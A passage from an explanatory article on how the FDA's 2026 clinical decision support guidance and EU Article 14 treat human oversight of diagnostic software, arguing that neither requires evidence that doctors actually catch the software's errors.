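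In the US, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approach depends on whether software is a medical device. Its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. Software that advises health professionals isn't a device if it meets four criteria, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The fourth is that the software is meant to let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation. The guidance isn't binding, but the criteria come from a 2016 law.

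A differential list could qualify, since one of the FDA's examples is software that suggests diagnoses to a clinician from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. An explanation such as "reflux, because the pain follows meals" might satisfy the fourth criterion without revealing the gap in the woman's history. But the FDA also recommends that such software point out missing or unusual inputs, according to CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulatory compliance. A line reading "effect of exertion not recorded" would be more useful to her doctor than a longer explanation of reflux.

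The FDA also takes the position that people may not have time to independently review advice from software for time-critical decisions, as the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). But the FDA hasn't said clearly which decisions are time-critical. It probably wouldn't include a routine clinic visit, even if the doctor spends only 15 seconds on the report. Covington adds that the guidance covers only tools for professionals, so it doesn't settle how the FDA would treat the part of an intake tool that questions or advises patients.

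Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's fourth criterion requires evidence that oversight works. Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee effectively, but it doesn't specify how many errors they must catch, and the technical standards that might fill in the details are late. The FDA's criterion concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so a company can meet it without showing that doctors read the explanation. The FDA also recommends describing the software's clinical validation, but that validation could test the software alone. Other rules for medical devices may require more evidence for some products.

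*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a stricter approach for AI systems that make claims about people. An institution would have to state the claim it relies on, supply evidence for it in the setting where it will be used, and say in advance what happens if the evidence fails. If regulators applied the same standard to oversight, a clinic that described its doctors as a safeguard would have to measure how many wrong reports they catch.
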